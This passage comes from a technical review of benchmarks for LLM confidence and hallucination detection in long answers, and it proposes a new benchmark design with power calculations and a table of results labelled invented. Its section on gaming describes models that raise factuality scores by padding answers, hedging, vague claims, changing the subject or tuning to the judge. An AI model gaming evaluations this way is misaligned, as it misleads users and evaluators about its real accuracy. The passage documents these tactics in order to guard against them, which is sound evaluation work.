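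Results for reasoning models differed by developer. The gpt-oss and Magistral models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options, and their probabilities remained more spread out and at least roughly as well calibrated as those of the base models. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they had no access to the details. The Magistral result is weaker evidence because its reasoning rarely finished, so the researchers cut it off and added a sentence telling the model to choose a letter.

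They also argue that recalibration can't repair these collapsed probabilities. Their evidence doesn't show this, because they didn't test other temperatures. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 look almost the same but still rank one answer above the other, and Kadavath and colleagues had largely repaired the calibration of their tuned models by raising the temperature.

In the long-answer experiment, the models answered 250 questions from each dataset, counting the easy and hard parts of ARC separately. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, to 2,403 on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The marking still used only the conclusion:

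- For arithmetic, another prompt extracted the final number from each response.
- For multiple choice, the model considered each option separately, and another prompt determined whether the response accepted or rejected that option.

A response with a false step counted as correct if its conclusion was right. Because each long response gets a single verdict, the benchmark can't show whether a method finds the faulty step.

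The number of responses also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Each model gave ten responses to each arithmetic problem and to each of the four options in a multiple-choice question, so the 685,000 responses cover only 2,000 questions.

The researchers compared four ways of scoring confidence:

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Most models used a few high values, with little relation to accuracy |
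| P(True) | Many models gave values close to 1, right or wrong |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Values were close to 0 for nearly every response |
| Agreement among ten samples | Confidence rose with accuracy and was well calibrated |

Claim-conditioned probability failed largely because the researchers multiplied its scores over the whole response, and the product shrinks as the response gets longer, just as sequence probability does. The method was designed to score individual claims, so this result is only weak evidence about how well it does that.

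Agreement compares only the samples' conclusions, not how they were reached. If eight of ten solutions end with 42, each of the eight gets a confidence of 0.8. This is good evidence for using agreement on long calculations with a single result. A biography has no single result to compare, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to decide which answers are equivalent when questions are open-ended.

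One of their summary measures, the correlation between the confidence at the middle of each bin and the accuracy in that bin, is easy to misread. If accuracy rose in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.6 as confidence rose from 0 to 1, the correlation would be perfect but calibration would be very poor. The calibration plots and ECE are more informative.

### How SALT marks each part

Amit and colleagues avoid judges altogether. SALT, short for Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target, generates problems whose full answers a program can compute. Its six main tasks contain 1,748 problems and 54,797 units:

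| Task | What the model writes | Units per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product | 3 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 29 |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 13 |
| Logic | The variables whose truth values follow from some formulas | 21 |
| DNA | The partner of each letter in a sequence | 97 |
| Word collection | All words of one kind, such as colours, in order | 20 |

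Suppose a model multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and gives the product as rows (19, 22) and (43, 60). The last entry should be 50, so three of the four entries and one of the two rows are correct, but the answer as a whole is wrong. The probabilities of the tokens in each entry or row give the model's confidence in that entry or row, so the same answer can test confidence at every level.

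Computed labels remove the labelling errors that distort AUROC. The paper shows that mislabelling 10% of a balanced dataset could lower AUROC by as much as 0.20, depending on where the errors fall.

However, the marking depends strictly on position. If a passage mentions black, yellow and red, and the model lists only "yellow red", both words count as wrong because each is one place too early. When the researchers aligned the answers with an algorithm before marking them, precision (the share of written units that are correct) rose in every task, especially logic. They kept the strict rule because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still an error, which is reasonable, but the rule is harsh for lists.

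### Ranking entries and lines

SALT's main result is that a model's confidence often doesn't indicate which unit in an answer is wrong. For many of the more than 50 models, within-answer AUROC for single units was between 0.45 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Pooled AUROC was significantly higher for lines than for single units, so a model's probabilities may help a reader find a suspicious row of a matrix but not the wrong number in it.

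The difference between lines and units was small for DNA and larger for word collection, and the researchers don't claim to have fully explained it. Scoring words strictly by position may contribute, because a model that skips one colour can be rightly confident in every later word and still have them all marked wrong.

The result also applies only to the methods that Amit and colleagues tested: token probabilities, stated confidence and P(True). Of these, token probabilities did best. SALT's experiments did not include sampling or probes, the methods with the strongest results on biographies.

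Calibration got worse as answers went on. With average token probability as the measure of confidence, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. A single ECE for the whole answer would not show this change.

### Better answers with errors that are harder to find

The researchers compared pairs of similar models, one trained to reason and one not, and also prompted ordinary models to reason step by step. Reasoning training raised precision by about 78% but lowered AUROC. ECE improved too, but after further analysis the researchers attributed that improvement to the higher precision.

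It is unclear how much AUROC fell. The main text reports a drop of 23.3%, while an appendix reports a median drop of about 5% for reasoning models and 11.6% when they also received a prompt to reason. If AUROC started at 0.70, a 5% drop would be a modest loss, to 0.67, while a 23.3% drop would lower it to 0.54 and remove most of the useful signal.

Reasoning may lower AUROC by correcting the errors that were easiest to detect and leaving the difficult ones, without making the model worse at recognising its mistakes. Another, simpler cause may be that SALT measures token probabilities only in the final answer. If a model wrongly calculates 60 while reasoning and then copies it into the answer, the copied number can still have a high probability. This would fit the collapsed probabilities that Müller and colleagues found in some reasoning models.

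A reader may still prefer the reasoning model because it makes fewer errors. But higher accuracy shouldn't count as evidence that the model's confidence has become more useful for finding the errors that remain.

### Changing what the model has already written

In ordinary answers, mistakes tend to follow mistakes, but this could be because some problems are harder than others. Scoring strictly by position also creates runs of errors. Amit and colleagues therefore tested the effect of earlier mistakes directly, using the DNA task, where A pairs with T and C with G. Each correct letter depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake doesn't change what should come next.

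The experiment had four steps:

1. Take an answer that a model has partly written.
2. Replace some correct letters with wrong ones, or some wrong letters with correct ones.
3. Have the model write the next letter.
4. Compare the result with the letter it writes after the original text.

The researchers tested about 46,000 edited versions of 4,910 partial answers. Adding errors lowered the chance of a correct next letter by about 23 percentage points on average, while correcting errors raised it by about 12. The accuracy of the whole earlier answer mattered about twice as much as the accuracy of the last ten letters.

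This is good evidence that earlier mistakes can cause later ones. It doesn't show that they do so to the same extent in prose, and random edits may affect a model differently from its own mistakes.

Longer answers were also less accurate at the same level of earlier correctness. Nearly all of the estimated drop came in the first 67 letters. Length wasn't randomized, so this part of the result is only an association.

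### Long but not open-ended

The strict marking is possible because every SALT problem has one correct answer, such as a specific matrix, whereas many different biographies of the same person can be equally good. SALT therefore doesn't test whether a method can handle different wording, choose good claims to check or allow for reasonable omissions. Most of the errors models make on SALT also come from misapplying a rule or procedure, while errors in biographies often come from missing knowledge.

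These simplifications make SALT's negative results more informative. Each entry can be written only one way, so uncertainty about wording can't explain why token probabilities rank the entries badly. The labels also don't depend on a judge's opinion. A method that performs poorly under these conditions needs strong evidence from elsewhere before anyone uses it to find errors in a biography.

Good results on SALT would be weaker evidence, because a method could do well by detecting arithmetic slips and still miss a false date. In SALT's own comparison with other benchmarks, the confidence methods ranked fairly similarly on SALT and AIME, a mathematics competition, with rank correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE when SALT used lines. The rankings on SALT and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, agreed only weakly. If the best method changes between two tests with clear answers,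 it could easily change again for prose.

### What developers report

Developers publish test results in documents called system cards. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reports that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. An AI grader with web access checked the responses.

These benchmarks are useful for measuring accuracy, but they don't measure confidence. A model would get the same score whether it marked every false claim as doubtful or stated every one with certainty.

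Anthropic similarly reports that hallucination is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists tests for invented facts and for false statements about the input. It also says a calibrated model should express appropriate uncertainty and not guess when its confidence is low. This is a sensible standard, but a reader would need a measure such as ECE or within-answer AUROC to know how reliable the model's confidence in each claim is.

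Low error rates make that measurement harder. If 0.8% of a model's claims are false, a checker that wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones will mislabel more claims than the model got wrong.

### How the benchmarks compare

The benchmarks with the most reliable labels have a single correct answer or conclusion. Those with open-ended answers mostly depend on imperfect checkers and don't report how well confidence ranks the claims within an answer. UNCLE comes closest to testing how models express doubt in prose, but it specifies which facts to cover. FActScore measures the accuracy of claims but not confidence in them. The biographies and science questions of Bouchard and colleagues allow many valid answers, but they don't measure what those answers leave out.

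| Benchmark | Long output | Many valid answers | Verdict per unit | Reliable labels | Within-answer ranking | Stated uncertainty | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Polygraph, questions, translations and summaries | Mostly no | Some tasks | No | Varies by task | No | Numbers, for questions | Not separately |
| LM-Polygraph, biographies | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI labels, 89–98% agreement with people | No | No | No |
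| Müller and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Mostly, for conclusions | No | Numbers | No |
| SALT | Most tasks | No | Yes | Yes, computed | Yes | Numbers | Yes, through recall |
| UNCLE | Yes | Partly | Yes | AI labels, about 5% errors | No | Hedges | Partly, through required facts |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI labels | No | Numbers | No |
| FActScore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Human labels, 88–96% agreement | No | No | No |

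## Designing a benchmark for long open-ended answers

A better benchmark would mix several kinds of task and report results for each separately, because no single kind is likely to combine open-ended requests, reliable labels and a test of confidence within each answer.

### The specification

1. Score the text the model actually wrote. A model may be more or less sure of a rewritten claim than of its original sentence, so each claim should keep a link to the words it came from. The benchmark should also publish the model's token scores, as Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) did in *MUCH*, a set of 4,873 answers in four European languages. Researchers can then test new methods on the same answers.

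2. Give each unit a verdict, and give every method the same units. Otherwise a method could win just by dividing the text differently. Dentan and colleagues use a fixed algorithm that always divides a text the same way and can take as little as 0.2% of the time needed to write it. Someone should also judge the whole answer. As *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) points out, a biography that merges two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer, can pass a check of each claim.

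3. Report pooled and within-answer AUROC, because a good pooled score can hide a failure to rank the claims within each answer. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) splits AUROC into comparisons within groups and between groups, which would make such a failure visible.

4. Score omissions by importance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compares two answers about the planets. One leaves out that there are eight, and the other leaves out that Venus is one of them. Both get the same precision and recall, although the first omission matters much more. People should therefore list the key facts for each request before they see any answers.

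5. Test stated uncertainty. The model should give a number for each claim, as in *Think Through Uncertainty*, and separately write an answer with hedges in its own words. Readers then say how likely each hedged claim seems. For the whole answer, the model can state a range, such as 70% to 90% of claims correct, much like the intervals that *PIE* (2025) predicts for an answer's score. A model that gives 90% ranges should capture the true share in about 90% of its answers.

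6. Include requests where variety is legitimate. "Tell me about Marie Curie" leaves the choice of facts open, while "Describe Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes" largely settles it. If both answers date the chemistry prize to 1911, the claim is equally true in both. A method that gives it much less confidence in the first answer is mistaking variety for doubt.

### Three kinds of task

| Part | Contents | What it can show | What it can't show |
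|---|---|---|---|
| Computable tasks | 300 newly generated problems, such as matrices and timetables | Whether confidence finds the wrong entry, without labelling errors | Whether the method works on facts or free wording |
| Fact-checked prose | 500 requests for biographies and explanations | Whether confidence finds false claims, and which key facts are missing | Whether advice is any good |
| Expert-judged advice and plans | 100 requests, with five experts for each answer | Whether confidence predicts expert approval | Whether a plan would work, or what other people would think of it |

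A program could narrow the gap between the first two parts by inventing records for fictional people and asking a model to write biographies from them. The model could choose its own wording, but the correct facts would be known. This would test whether the records support the model's claims rather than what the model knows about the world.

The third part can include requests such as suggesting names for a bakery. Experts judge whether each name is suitable, so a method loses points if it assigns high uncertainty to ten good names because they differ.

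Experts will sometimes disagree about the same plan. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends measures that preserve this variation. One way is to compare the model's confidence with each expert's verdict separately, rather than with the majority verdict. Five experts are too few to measure a single plan's approval rate precisely (the standard error is about 0.22), so this comparison can only test calibration over many plans.

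### How much 12,500 claims can tell us

The prose part has 500 requests. With about 25 claims per answer, that makes 12,500 claims for each model, but claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + correlation × (claims per answer − 1)

*GYROval* (2026) credits this idea to Kish and applies it to language-model evaluation. If claims in the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 24 = 5.8. The 12,500 claims then provide as much information as about 2,150 independent ones.

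The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, which should be replaced with a measured value from a small pilot. A correlation of 0.1 would leave the equivalent of about 3,700 independent claims, and 0.4 would leave about 1,200. The effect can be large in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for correlation between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test.

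Doubling the length of each answer to 50 claims would raise the effective number of claims only from about 2,150 to 2,300, while doubling the number of requests would double it.

Suppose 80% of the claims are right and a method has a pooled AUROC of 0.75. Medical researchers often estimate the precision of an AUROC with a formula by Hanley and McNeil, given in *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of a lung condition:

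variance = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(A ÷ (2 − A) − A²) + (r − 1)(2A² ÷ (1 + A) − A²)] ÷ (w × r)

Here A is the AUROC, w is the number of wrong claims and r is the number of right ones. With w = 430 and r = 1,720, the standard error is 0.014, so the 95% margin of error is about ±0.03.

To detect a difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error. This table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the scores of two methods on the same answers, and none between the scores of two models:

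| Comparison | Smallest difference the design reliably detects |
|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC, two methods on the same answers | 0.04 |
| Pooled AUROC, two models | 0.06 |
| Within-answer AUROC, two methods on the same answers | 0.03 |
| ECE, two overconfident models | 0.03 |

The within-answer figure also depends on the assumptions that AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.25 across answers and that about 415 of the 500 answers contain both right and wrong claims. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated method could have an ECE of about 0.02 because of chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin.

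A difference of 0.04 is bigger than many of the improvements papers report. IUQ's advantage over counting supporting samples, for example, was 0.02 to 0.03. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.02 in pooled AUROC would take about 2,000 requests. Treating all 12,500 claims as independent would wrongly suggest that 500 requests were enough.

The design effect applies to averages and only roughly to AUROC, so these are planning estimates. *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* describes AUROC methods for clustered data, and resampling whole answers would also work. The 100 expert-judged requests need more care because, in simulations with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

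Comparing many methods also makes false positives more likely. Ten methods make 45 pairs, so at the 5% significance level about two pairs would look significantly different by chance even if all ten methods were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a software library, corrects for this across every comparison, including any that a researcher doesn't report.

### What human checking would cost

An automatic judge can label all 12,500 claims, but people should check a random sample of its verdicts. Having two people each check 100 answers would cost $800 at the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid. If the judge is wrong about 10% of the claims, this sample would measure its error rate to within about 3 percentage points.

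The 100 answers are also enough to test whether a method's advantage holds with human labels, but only if that advantage is about 0.09 or more in pooled AUROC. To test smaller differences, people would have to check all 500 answers, which would cost $4,000 with two people.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) do not use human checking in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They call its cost prohibitive, citing the same figure of $4 per answer. That claim is hard to accept for a benchmark, since one person could check 100 answers for $400.

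Experts cost more. If five experts each spend 20 minutes on each of 100 plans, the work takes about 167 hours and costs $10,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. The cost recurs because each new model writes new plans, so it would make sense to run this part only for major releases.

### Baselines and a sample results table

Every new method should compete with three simple ones:

- Constant confidence gives every claim the average accuracy from a separate set of practice requests.
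- Answer length gives all the claims in an answer the same confidence, based on how long the answer is.
- Simple entailment, which held its own against more complicated methods in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, uses five further samples. A new method that needs more computation should have to beat it clearly.

The following numbers are invented. All five methods score the same 500 answers, which average 20 right claims and 5 wrong ones each. The last column shows how many errors a reader finds per answer by checking the five claims with the lowest confidence, breaking ties at random.

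| Method (invented results) | Pooled AUROC | Within-answer AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Errors found in five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Answer length | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Simple entailment | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| Method A | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| Method B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 2.1 |

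Method A has the highest pooled AUROC, but its lead of 0.02 over Method B is within the margin of error. Method A is only slightly better than chance within answers. Its scores mostly reflect how difficult the topic is, so they could help an editor decide which biographies to check but not which claims. Method B is better for finding errors within an answer.

Simple entailment ranks claims much better than constant confidence, but it has the same Brier score because its confidences are too far from the true frequencies. Recalibrating them on the practice requests could fix this without changing the ranking.

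A table comparing models needs more columns, including the number of claims per answer, the share of those claims that are right and the share of key facts covered. If one model gets 94% of its claims right but covers 40% of the key facts, and another gets 80% right and covers 85%, neither is simply better.

Combining all these results into one headline score would bring back the problem of giving a long answer a single confidence. A method with a within-answer AUROC of 0.90 on matrices and 0.50 on prose would average 0.70, the same as a method with 0.70 on both, even though the first method can't find errors in prose.

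### Ways to score well without being useful

Any benchmark that people care about will attract attempts to raise the score, and some will succeed by accident. These are the most likely ways:

- Writing fewer claims. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model to imitate its most accurate answers, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The check is to report how many key facts each answer covers.

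- Writing vaguer claims. "Curie won a major prize in the early twentieth century" is safer than naming the prize and the year. The list of key facts should state the detail required, so that this sentence gets no credit for the 1911 chemistry prize.

- Adding obvious or repeated claims. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models trained to do this could reach over 80% factual precision without saying anything substantial. Padding also inflates AUROC. If an answer with 20 right and 5 wrong claims has an AUROC of 0.70, adding 25 obvious truths with very high confidence raises it to 0.87. The CORE method removes claims that imply one another and gives little weight to ones like "Curie was a person". If scores drop sharply after this filtering, padding was probably responsible.

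- Changing the subject. Asked about Leon Wildes, a model that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues were training said that Wildes was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding accuracy and detail together made this worse. Accuracy rose to 74.5%, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. Reviewers should therefore mark irrelevant claims, and the benchmark should leave them out of the count.

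- Hedging everything. The check is to ask short questions to find out what the model knows, as UNCLE does, and then count how many known facts it states plainly. Its confidences should also have a better Brier score than constant confidence.

- Tuning to the judge. A model can learn which wording a judge prefers. The final test should use a judge that played no part in training, along with the human labels. Santilli and colleagues warn that writing style could also bias a judge and a confidence score in the same direction. One useful test comes from *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), which adds phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. This shouldn't change their accuracy, so a good judge's verdicts should stay the same.

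- Memorizing the items. Amit and colleagues avoid this by generating new problems, which works for the computable part. For prose, the organisers can keep a random half of the requests private and compare results on the two halves. With 250 requests in each, this would reliably detect a gap of about 5 percentage points in accuracy or 0.08 in pooled AUROC, so it would catch only fairly serious memorization.

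### Validity and upkeep

A benchmark is valid to the extent that its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with evidence of their validity, 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The organisers should test directly whether better confidence scores help people find errors, because that is the conclusion that matters. They should give readers a text and ten minutes to correct it, and show confidence scores to only half of them. If a method does well on the benchmark but its scores don't help these readers, the benchmark is measuring the wrong thing.

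Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a language model to pick fact-seeking questions from real chatbot conversations, but it let through many poor ones. People can choose 500 requests for the benchmark by hand instead. They should sample from real conversations across many topics and include some requests in several wordings.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found many weaknesses that would also affect this one. They report that 79% of the benchmarks mainly used pass-or-fail rates, 89% tested models on fixed data, and only 34% documented their blind spots. This benchmark's blind spots would include multi-turn conversations, most languages, and any advice that takes years to prove right or wrong.

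Yu and colleagues also recommend combining benchmark results with data on how often each situation occurs in real use. Suppose a model gets 10% of its claims wrong for well-known people and 60% wrong for obscure ones. A benchmark with equal numbers of both would report an error rate of 35%. If only a tenth of real requests are about obscure people, users would see an error rate of 15%. Reporting the groups separately lets readers weight each group by how often it occurs in their own use.

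Each release needs a version number and an exact record of the requests, model settings, judge and judge's instructions, because a small change to any of them can change the results. If the organisers change the judge, they need to repeat the human check. They should also replace some requests each year, update facts that have changed, and keep other requests the same so that people can compare releases.

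Better models will also make the benchmark less precise. If only 2% of claims are wrong, the 12,500 claims contain 250 errors, equivalent to about 43 independent ones. The smallest difference in pooled AUROC that the design can reliably detect then rises from 0.04 to about 0.12. The organisers would have to add more requests or harder ones, and report the harder ones separately so that readers don't conclude from the scores that models have become worse.
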